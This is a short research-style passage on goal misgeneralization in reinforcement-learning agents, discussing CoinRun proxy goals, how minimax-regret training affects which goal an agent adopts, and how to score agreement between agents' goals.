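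Those transitions are between policies that earn different amounts of reward. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level can both have zero regret in training. The formula would then favor the goal with the lower λ. Researchers could test this prediction by training agents for each goal and estimating λ for both. Real agents might not follow this prediction, because they have to find rewards by exploring and may come across one goal much earlier than the other.

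The training objective also affects which hypothesis a model adopts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that an agent can adopt a proxy goal when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret over levels. In grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly generated levels produced agents that pursued the proxy. Methods that choose levels by regret were more robust, but they didn't always find the policy required by the theory. A ranking of goals made for one of these objectives could therefore be wrong for the other, even with the same agent and set of possible levels.

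An agreement score for goals would also need to define agreement differently. Researchers could reward two agents for getting the coin on levels where it has moved, then compare them on new levels. If the agents take different routes to the coin, comparing their actions would lower the score even though they share a goal. Comparing which objects they reach would avoid this, as long as the test levels put the coin where an agent heading for the end of the level would miss it.
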